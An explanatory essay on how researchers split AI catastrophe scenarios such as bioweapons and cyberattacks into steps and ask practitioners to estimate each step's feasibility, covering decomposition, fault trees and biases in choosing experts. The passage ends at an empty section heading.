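# Asking bench scientists how feasible each step of an AI catastrophe scenario is

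## Why researchers ask practitioners about single steps

Researchers take seriously several ways that artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe, including biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Most of these scenarios require a person or an AI system to do practical work that can fail, such as making something, breaking into something or keeping something running. To estimate how likely a whole scenario is, researchers split it into steps and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed. Some experts, such as bench scientists and security engineers, have done this kind of work themselves, while others know it from calculation and reading.

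Researchers ask practitioners about single steps because benchmark scores are not enough to estimate risk. AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A good score may mean that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, but it doesn't show how many people would misuse the answers, whether they would succeed or how much damage they would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore treats a capability score as an input to a risk calculation, whose output has to be a likelihood and an amount of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) computes that output as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a given sequence of events, the probability that the sequence then runs to its end, and the harm that results. AI could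 raise any of the three, and benchmarks don't directly measure the size of the change.

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI risk models lack this check because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and few people have documented the near misses. Waiting for the missing data would defeat the purpose of the models. Even in computer security, where incidents are plentiful, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

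So researchers use experts' judgment in place of the data, though people who use this method have reservations about it. Jackson and colleagues see the growing reliance on it as partly making up for weak evaluations, and warn that too much reliance shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective opinion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used experts' probabilities for decades. Its staff's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) accepts the method where gathering more data is impractical, but not as a substitute for gathering it.

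### The basic terms

Baking supplies harmless examples of the vocabulary.

A threat pathway is a sequence of events that leads from an AI capability to serious harm. A step is one event in the pathway that must succeed, given that the earlier ones did. By analogy, a novice making croissants with a recipe app must get the recipe, make the dough, fold in the butter and bake the result. Folding in the butter, once the dough has turned out well, is one step.

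The words "given that" matter because the estimates for each step are multiplied together. Suppose a novice makes usable dough 80% of the time, folds the butter properly in half of those cases, and bakes properly in half of the cases where both earlier steps succeed. The chance of croissants is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A baker who lowered the estimate for baking because the dough might be bad would count that failure twice.

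Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning experts' knowledge into stated probabilities or quantities. For example, a researcher might ask five bakers, in the same words and by a plan fixed in advance, for the probability that a novice's first croissants will rise. Chatting with a baker about croissants would not count. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for health care in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, counting an elicitation as structured only if the organisers prepare a protocol beforehand and then use it.

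Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves someone's performance compared with existing tools such as the internet. If 20 novices in 100 succeed with cookbooks and web searches, and 30 in 100 succeed when they also have an AI assistant, the uplift is ten percentage points. The figure would be much larger if the comparison were with novices who had no help, so an uplift figure means little unless the comparison is stated.

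The main argument for putting practitioners on a panel is that they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to convey in writing. A baker's feel for when dough has rested long enough is an example. A practitioner is someone who has attempted the kind of work a step requires, which in a laboratory science means an experimentalist or bench scientist. A theorist judges the same step from calculation, simulation or published literature. Written instructions can look complete to a theorist but omit something that everyone who has done the work knows.

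Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they turn out to be right. When a well-calibrated baker is 70% sure that a batch will rise, about seven such batches in ten do. A skilled baker can still be a poor judge of odds, so some organisers test their experts on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

### Four questions about feasibility

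An expert who calls a step "feasible" may be answering any of four questions: whether the step is physically possible, whether a skilled team could do it, whether a novice could, or how much AI changes the answer. The same expert can consistently answer yes to the first and almost certainly not to the third. If the survey doesn't specify which question it means, panel members may be estimating different things, and an average of their numbers has no clear meaning.

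Theorists are strongest at judging whether a step is physically possible. A food chemist who has never baked can work out whether butter and dough will stay in separate layers at a given temperature. Bench experience also helps answer this question, since a single success shows that the step is possible, but a string of failures may reflect the equipment, the method or the person.

Practitioners' most direct evidence is about whether a skilled team could do the work, because they have seen how often such work succeeds and how long it takes. But their experience comes from particular workplaces, and a scientist used to a well-equipped lab may misjudge what the same team could do in a poorly equipped one. Researchers therefore have to specify who is on the team and what resources it has. For cyberattacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend an existing scale from RAND, an American research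 institute, with five levels ranging from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Practitioners find it harder to judge what novices could do. The beginners they remember, including themselves and any they trained, had usually chosen the trade and had a teacher and a working laboratory. Practitioners may also underestimate a step's difficulty because they have forgotten how clumsy they once were, or overestimate it out of pride in their craft. The argument from tacit knowledge doesn't show which error is more likely. There is some evidence that expertise doesn't guarantee accurate judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) predicted the results of a laboratory trial of novices better than biosecurity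 or virology experts did.

A bench scientist who has never used an AI assistant can describe what beginners find difficult about a step, but can only guess whether the assistant would help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both the domain and AI, and that such people are even scarcer than domain experts. Estimates of AI's effect also go out of date as new models appear, much faster than estimates of what a skilled team could do unaided.

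Researchers can get around the scarcity by telling experts what the AI system can do and asking only about the consequences. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) piloted this approach on a single step of a cybercrime scenario, the development and deployment of malware. The researchers gave cybersecurity experts a baseline probability of 25% that the criminals would succeed without help from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). That figure came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts then looked at five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each, estimated the probability of success if that task were the hardest one the criminals' model could solve.

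The experts' estimates of the chance of success were 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest tasks. Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the figures are now useful mainly as an illustration of the method. The estimates assume that the criminals could get access to the model's capabilities, and the organisers did not include the chance that they could. Even so, the experts disagreed widely, and the organisers dropped two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. Specialists can misread even a carefully specified question about one step, so a loose question about "feasibility" is unlikely to work better.

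### From bombing estimates to AI risk

Expert elicitation is much older than concern about AI. In the early 1950s, two researchers at RAND, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167–360. Nobody could check whether this range was right, and four of the seven experts were economists. The report stayed secret for about ten years.

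The procedure became known as Delphi, a family of methods in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and answer again. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is an early journal account. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explained that Delphi was meant for opinion, his term for the broad middle ground between knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, and speculation, which has little or none. Policy analysts had good methods for handling knowledge but almost none for handling opinion.

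In 1968, RAND ran ten experiments to see whether Delphi helped, collecting about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. The subjects were university students answering almanac-style questions of general fact, a task quite different from specialists judging whether a piece of technical work would succeed. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND published.

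Splitting a catastrophe into steps came from nuclear engineering. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them into an estimate for the whole. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of the technique on a complex engineered system and name it as an inspiration for their own field. Many of the probabilities had to come from experts, and critics attacked how the study gathered their judgments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, NUREG-1150 (1990), covered five American plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* explains that this study used a more formal process, which also made possible the full analysis of uncertainty that the 1975 study had lacked. Regulators and power companies have since used expert elicitation to estimate the frequency of coolant leaks, the rate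 of human error, and the hazard from earthquakes. The US Department of Energy used it to estimate the chance of a volcanic event at a planned nuclear waste repository.

The case for asking experts in those studies was slightly different from the case for asking practitioners. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the NUREG-1150 method, argues that when events are too rare or too severe to settle questions by observation, the people who have studied them have the best information. For the late stages of a reactor meltdown, there is hardly anyone else to ask. Nobody has experience of a whole AI catastrophe, but some of the steps resemble work that people do for legitimate reasons every week. Asking about single steps instead of the whole scenario lets those people report how that work usually goes.

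These methods reached AI risk work between 2024 and 2026, partly because of regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. In early work in 2024, forecasters predicted what AI models would be able to do. The malware pilot followed in March 2025. By December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues had built a full procedure on the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi that does not require consensus. They also tried using language models as stand-in experts, because few people know both AI and the domain in question.

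However, few published studies cover each step of a threat pathway by asking people who have attempted that step. Most of the evidence comes from studies with similar designs. The malware pilot covered one step, and its organisers chose people for their knowledge of cybersecurity and AI, without requiring experience of the work they were asked about. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question.

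The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the end of the pathway, namely the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified capabilities. Because each estimate covers the whole pathway, a reader cannot tell which steps the experts thought would become easier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, is even further from asking practitioners about single steps. Its participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as one in an AI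 laboratory or a policy institute, or a record of research in the field, but they did not need hands-on experience of any step.

A small experiment comes closer to testing whether experts can judge steps at all. While building their cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues asked a security specialist to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given. The specialist objected to all three. But the experiment had only one reviewer and three planted errors, and noticing that a probability is wrong is easier than estimating it accurately.

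## Dividing a scenario into steps

That specialist could review twelve separate probabilities only because Murray and colleagues had already divided a cyberattack into steps. Modellers choose the steps before any expert answers a question, and their choice affects how hard the questions are and what the answers leave out. Engineers have two standard ways to divide a scenario, one starting from the harm and the other from the first event.

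### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The engineer writes the unwanted outcome at the top, lists the events that could directly cause it, then lists the causes of those, and stops at causes simple enough to estimate. If the outcome is a car that won't start, the first row might include a flat battery, a fuel system fault and an ignition fault. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them to the outcome. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, a driver is stranded if the car won't start and nobody nearby can help. From the finished tree, the engineer can then read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. Touzet and colleagues suggest starting with these when there is too much to quantify. The method's standard handbook dealt with nuclear power, but engineers in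 many other fields adopted it, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts.

An event tree starts from a first event and works forwards. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases an AI model without sufficient safeguards, and the model can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Each complete path ends in its own outcome, from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of each branch is conditional on the events before it.

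Engineers often combine an event tree, which shows the order of events, with fault trees, which they use to work out how likely each safeguard in the event tree is to fail. A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

The chain model, common in work on AI misuse, is simpler than an event tree because it follows only the path on which every step succeeds. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so a plain chain cannot represent an attacker who tries again after failing or switches to another method halfway through.

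### Published chains

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) proposed a risk chain for biology in *Who Should We Fear More*. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of a typical risk chain. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) divides biological risk into five steps. Murray and colleagues developed their structure for cyberattacks but intend it for other kinds of misuse too.

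| Model | Parts, by label |
|---|---|
| Sandberg and Nelson | Intention, idea, biological data, live artifact, culturing and testing, release |
| Walsh | Ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization, deployment or delivery |
| Murray and colleagues | Number of actors, attempts per actor per year, success at each necessary step, damage per successful attack |

The two biological chains cover much the same events but divide them into different steps. Sandberg and Nelson separate data from the live artifact, which separates computer work from laboratory work, but Walsh's chain doesn't make this distinction. An expert's probability for "acquisition" in Walsh's chain would have no obvious place in Sandberg and Nelson's, and the people with hands-on experience of a step would differ too.

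Murray and colleagues' structure differs more, because the chain of steps is only one of its four parts. Suppose an AI system raised the number of attempts from 10 a year to 50 but left each attempt's chance of success at 1%. Walsh's probability, which describes the execution of a single plan, would stay the same, while Murray and colleagues' estimate of annual damage would rise fivefold. Other models divide the scenario differently again; GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for instance, has six parameters. The choice of division affects the result. When the National Academies reviewed a 2006 bioterrorism assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, they observed that its risk rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps.

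The number of steps can also change which actors look most dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each independent step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, if an event occurs, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, despite the larger number of weak ones. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Each added step multiplies the stronger actor's advantage. An actor who succeeds at 90% of steps is 1.8 times as likely to get through one step as an actor who succeeds at 50%, but about 19 times as likely to get through five. The result depends on the number of real hurdles, not on how finely a scenario is divided. Splitting a 50% step into two steps of about 71% each leaves the overall chance of success unchanged.

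Walsh tried out the five-step chain on data from an OpenAI study in which 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks, each roughly matching a step. Half had only the internet and half also had a chatbot, and biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success, drew one for each step and multiplied the five together, repeating this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, a threefold gap compounded from modest gaps at each step. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The percentages are not estimates of real risk, since a score of 5 out of 10 for a written plan doesn't mean a 50% chance of carrying it out. Walsh acknowledges that planning differs from execution and presents the exercise as theoretical.

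Walsh also warns that a chain may oversimplify parts of a scenario, and that real misuse might not include every step. The paired scenarios, with and without AI, have the same steps because Walsh judged that the AI tools of 2024 could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. If a newer system removed a step, a panel that estimated the old steps one by one would miss the change.

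### When to split a step and when to stop

Before dividing scenarios into steps, Murray and colleagues chose which ones to model. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations. They narrowed these down by plausibility, historical frequency and how AI might help, and settled on nine after consulting four cybersecurity experts, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by their research organisation, SaferAI. They concede that this method favours familiar kinds of attack over new ones that AI might make possible.

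Within a scenario, the modellers start from frequency, probability of success and harm, the three terms of their risk calculation. For misuse, they split frequency into actors and attempts because AI could tempt more people to attack or let existing attackers work faster.

The modellers divide the probability of success most finely. They work back from the damage, much as in a fault tree, and keep splitting until they think an expert could estimate each step and the steps capture all the ways AI could matter. They leave out anything that isn't necessary for success. For example, brushing croissants with egg improves the colour, but they rise without it, so it would not be a step. The modellers also leave out steps whose causes of failure an earlier step already covers, and avoid steps whose results would lead the attacker to take different paths.

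The last rule is to leave a step whole when choosing how to split it would introduce more error than letting experts consider every route at once. This usually happens when there are data on how often something succeeds but not on how. For example, if a cookery school knows that 40% of its beginners' croissants rise, but not what went wrong with the others, a modeller may get a better estimate by using the 40% than by combining guesses about the dough and butter.

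According to SaferAI's post, the modellers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that distinguishes an attacker's objectives (tactics) from the methods of achieving them (techniques). They did not divide tactics into techniques for state-backed attackers, whose methods are often unknown, or where a tactic nearly always succeeds, since the extra detail would barely change the total.

The rules reflect a trade-off between detail and time. A narrow question is easier to answer because the expert has fewer things to keep in mind. Narrow steps also show where the risk comes from, and they match AI benchmarks better, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But every extra step takes time. One model often has tens of parameters, most of which need estimates at about five levels of AI capability, and Murray and colleagues say completing it can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

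Dividing a scenario into fine steps also leaves out routes that nobody listed. An expert asked whether a state-backed attacker will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out, whatever the method. If the modeller asks about two named methods instead, the estimate leaves out any others. Suppose each named method has an independent 20% chance of working. Combining them with an OR gate gives a 36% chance that at least one works. If unlisted methods add another independent 10% chance, the true figure is about 42%. Modellers normally account for unlisted methods with a "leak" term, an allowance for causes outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to keep their first version simple, and say they don't claim to have included every path.

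Experts may also picture different mechanisms when they estimate narrow steps. A baker asked about making croissant dough may imagine a recipe that suits a machine, while another asked about folding in the butter imagines softer dough made by hand. Both estimates could be sensible, but multiplying them would give a figure that applies to no actual batch of croissants. Murray and colleagues argue that broad questions avoid this problem because everyone estimates the same outcome, whatever route they have in mind.

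### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. Their full tree of reasons a car might not start had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of participants, mostly students, divided 100 imagined failures among the seven branches and put about 8 in the last. A second group saw the tree without three of the named branches, to which the first group had assigned 39 failures. To account for the missing branches, the second group would have had to put about 47 failures under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there.

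Experienced garage mechanics also adjusted too little. When the researchers removed three branches, the mechanics increased the last category by only about half as much as they should have. In a later study of the same bias, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People might fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention, be unsure which branch a cause belongs under, or trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Failing to think of causes was the broadest threat to the estimates, and uncertainty about categories sometimes added to it.

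These experiments asked people to divide failures among alternative causes, so they are most relevant to steps that an attacker could complete in several ways. If the diagram omits a route, the expert may well forget it too. Adding a box for "other routes" would help, but the mechanics had such a box and still assigned too few failures to it.

The opposite error is also possible, because people tend to find an event likelier when someone spells out its parts. Fischhoff and colleagues saw this when they presented one branch of the tree as two separate branches and participants gave it more weight. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general account of the effect in *Support Theory*. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as against B is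 the support for A divided by the support for both:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Dividing an event into parts brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together can seem better supported than the whole, even though the event is the same. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

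A modeller can push an estimate in either direction without meaning to, because listing in detail how a step could succeed, or how it could fail, should make that outcome seem likelier. Bench scientists can supply long lists of mishaps.

Support theory offers less guidance on dividing a scenario into steps that must all succeed. Small errors in the estimates for each step can accumulate. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the overall chance is about 90%, but if cautious experts estimate 95% for each, the product is about 60%. Murray and colleagues guard against this by excluding unnecessary steps. They also don't ask experts how AI would change a probability that is already above 85%.

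### Whether splitting improves accuracy

The evidence that splitting helps comes mostly from estimates of quantities with known answers. For example, someone could estimate how many croissants a city eats in a year by guessing the total, or by multiplying guesses for the number of residents and the number each one eats. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten estimation problems to 280 people, who produced 1,078 estimates. Splitting improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates worse for other problems. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), recommends splitting mainly when people are very uncertain about the total and know more about the parts.

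These findings give some support to dividing the whole scenario into steps, because the annual probability of an AI catastrophe is both extreme and uncertain. They give less support to dividing a step further once a practitioner can judge it from experience. The evidence is also indirect, because estimating the probability of a step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, is a less familiar task than estimating a number of residents.

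In the discussion below a post by SaferAI's modellers, a commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked about the total annual damage rather than about each step. Experts estimating the total can allow for the way profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses make defenders spend more, which a fixed list of steps omits. The commenter also distrusted agreement on narrow questions. Experts who agree about every step but not about the total presumably disagree with how the modeller combines the steps, and asking only about the steps hides that disagreement.

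The modellers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrower questions easier to reason about. They cited older research, including studies by O'Hagan (1988) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), as evidence that splitting a question improves estimates, but granted that the gain might be lost when the pieces are recombined. They had not compared the two approaches themselves because they lacked time and the money to pay experts. They hope to use both and check one against the other.

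They also feared that experts asked about the total would each have a different scenario in mind. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, argue that narrow steps invite differing assumptions. Both can be true. A narrow question can specify the attacker and the target but leave the method open. A broad question leaves more open, but its answers at least estimate the same quantity, so it makes sense to average them. It doesn't make sense to multiply estimates for separate steps if they assume incompatible methods.

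Dividing a scenario into fine steps has not been proven to make estimates more accurate. The modellers' stronger reason for doing it is to find out which parts of an attack contribute most to the risk, which they can't learn from a single total.

### The whole chain or one step

Peppin and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse the whole chain of steps leading to harm. Early studies of AI and biological risk mostly tested whether chatbots helped people find information and make plans. Peppin and colleagues point out that these steps usually come early, and that harm also requires materials, specialised skills and laboratory work. At the end of 2024 they knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at later steps. They therefore thought that better planning might still leave an attack unlikely.

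Their argument is a reason not to treat a result about one step as a measure of the whole risk. But a result about one step can still be informative, because the chance of completing a chain can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest step. If one necessary step succeeds 2% of the time, the chain succeeds at most 2% of the time. Improvements at such a step also matter most. Raising it from 2% to 20% makes the whole chain ten times as likely to succeed, if nothing else changes, whereas raising a 90% step to 100% makes the chain only about a ninth more likely to succeed.

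The same reasoning applies to the malware pilot, where experts raised the 25% baseline for one step to 40–65% for the most capable model. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, the whole attack would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed, whatever the other probabilities were. This is a strong assumption, since a model that helps with one step may well help with others.

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose study of AI-assisted cyberattacks Murray and colleagues discuss, count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. They then estimate how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. Finding the bottleneck requires at least a rough look at every step, so studying single steps depends on the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues want. It also depends on a complete list of routes, because if the diagram omits a way around the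 2% step, 2% is no longer an upper limit.

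## Choosing whom to ask, and how the choice biases the answer

Once modellers have settled on the steps, they have to find people who can estimate how feasible each one is. The people who answer are never a random sample of everyone who knows the work, and how they differ from the rest can push the estimates up or down.

### The case for practitioners

Besides tacit knowledge, practitioners know about failures that nobody published. Journals mostly print experiments that worked, so a theorist who judges a technique by its literature sees few of the abandoned attempts. A bench scientist who has used the technique knows about their own failed attempts and has probably heard about failures in other labs too.

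The case that tacit knowledge matters in developing biological weapons relies heavily on interviews with people from former state programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* combines archival research with interviews of former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that such weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, that programmes rarely got the results they expected, however much they spent, and that the main barrier is access to knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, who has also interviewed people from former programmes, likewise stresses the social setting in which scientists acquire and pass on skills. A 2024 podcast summary from George Mason University extends Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis to AI, on the ground that new tools require new expertise, but it predates today's AI systems.

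In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that the interviews covered technicians, managers and administrative staff as well as scientists from several specialities. Many expert panels would have excluded the technicians because they lacked publications. However, the interviews collected people's memories of large state programmes and did not elicit probabilities that could be scored. It is also unclear how far those memories apply to a small group with a modern AI assistant.

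Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue instead that people can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. If they are right, a well-read theorist could judge a step nearly as well as someone who has done it, and an AI system trained on text could pass on much of the skill. But a panel without practitioners will tend to underestimate how hard the steps are if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right. Organisers who invite only one kind of expert are therefore assuming an answer to this dispute.

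Tacit knowledge also makes estimates harder to check, because someone who can't explain a skill in writing may not be able to explain a probability based on it. A baker who puts a novice's chances at 20% "from experience" could be right, but the organisers and the rest of the panel have no reasoning to examine.

Still, official assessments may suffer more from too little contact with scientists than from too much trust in them. According to International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, American intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc relationships with scientific advisers. The brief also criticises assessments that dwell on abstract technical details and neglect the social and scientific conditions in which people work. Practitioners can describe those conditions at first hand.

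### Who is on the list

For most steps, nobody keeps a register of the people who have attempted them, so organisers compile names from publications, conference programmes and professional contacts. These sources over-represent people who stayed in the field and became known in it.

Surveying only people who still work in a field creates survivorship bias, because people who fail at a technique are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people try to learn a technique and 30 succeed. Later, 24 of those 30 are still in the field, but only 14 of the other 70 are. An organiser who asked these 38 people how their own attempts went would find a success rate of 63%, about twice the true rate of 30%.

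When experts on a panel estimate how feasible a step is, a careful one will allow for colleagues who gave up, but this requires remembering people who are no longer around. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the virologists who forecast the laboratory trial of novices were much too optimistic about how the novices would do. Survivorship bias could produce that error, but so could other things, such as forgetting what it is like to be a beginner.

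Scientists' careers can bias their answers in either direction. A scientist who is raising money for a technique has a reason to believe that it will soon work. The same scientist also has a reason to believe that criminals couldn't misuse it, because public alarm might bring restrictions. Participants in a Swiss project, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, came from more than 30 academic institutes, and most considered the risk of someone misusing biological material very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years and that only one large-scale case had occurred, the anthrax letters of 2001. They may well be right, but we can't tell from their answers alone how much self-interest influenced their view.

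AI researchers present a similar problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that their choice of career could bias their estimates of the danger downwards, since people who think a technology is likely to be disastrous may avoid building it. The paper adds that researchers' understanding of the technical challenges could push their estimates up, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

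### Who gets nominated

Organisers often ask the experts they have found to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. It can reach people who aren't on any public list, such as a skilled technician who has never published. But people nominate those they know. If the first invitations go to researchers who already worry about AI catastrophe, many of the nominees will share that worry, and the panel's agreement will look more independent than it is.

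Nomination also favours people with good reputations, and reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. The participants ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years' experience. After brief introductions, each privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered between five and ten such questions, to which the researchers knew the answers, discussed their answers as a group, and answered again.

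Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across workshops, even where most participants had met only that day. Ratings also rose with years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

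Reputation may still be a useful guide despite that result, because each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship reliably. In the second round, five of the six correlations favoured the highly rated experts, though one did so only barely. The questions also concerned established facts, not the chance that a piece of work would succeed. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as the most highly rated person, or more so, in all but one workshop, where that person did slightly better. An organiser with a limited budget would therefore do better to invite several competent people than to pursue the most famous one.

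*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* notes that choosing experts by experience, education or recommendation can produce a group that is too uniform in age, gender and credentials, and can exclude people who know the subject well. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* argues from decades of research that journal editors can't reliably identify the best reviewers in advance.

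### Who accepts and who finishes

Refusals can distort a panel more than the invitation list does, and organisers learn little about them because people who decline rarely say why. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides an unusually clear example. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to four groups. Two groups had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The first group's conference was on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the second group's pair of conferences was on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. The other two groups were members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors. Among other things, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to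 give the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

The two groups that knew the organisers answered most often and gave the highest probabilities. The reported average across all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, would give about 12%. Even that correction assumes that people who didn't reply would have answered like the members of their group who did.

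The gap between the two conference groups and the other two may come more from interest in the subject than from differences in hands-on experience. The members of both conference groups had travelled to a meeting about large questions in AI. Müller and Bostrom call these groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work.

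A study involving AI can attract people who favour the technology rather than those who worry about it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel of humans and AI systems. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (an average of 3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale), and they were more often men. The respondents were not experts, and they were stating an intention rather than accepting an invitation, but the result suggests that a study's topic and format affect which opinions it attracts.

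A time-consuming survey narrows the group further. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute invited 1,500 experts to its 2025 survey of biological risk and got only 46 completed responses, possibly because it warned them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Experimentalists with samples to look after may find it harder to spare those hours than policy analysts whose job is to think about risk.

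Experts may also drop out between rounds, and in a small panel this can change the result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose seven experts estimate a probability at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The median is 1%. If the two with the lowest estimates decide the exercise is a waste of time and leave, the median doubles to 2%. A reader who sees only the two medians might think discussion had made the experts more worried.

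### How much the choice changes the answers

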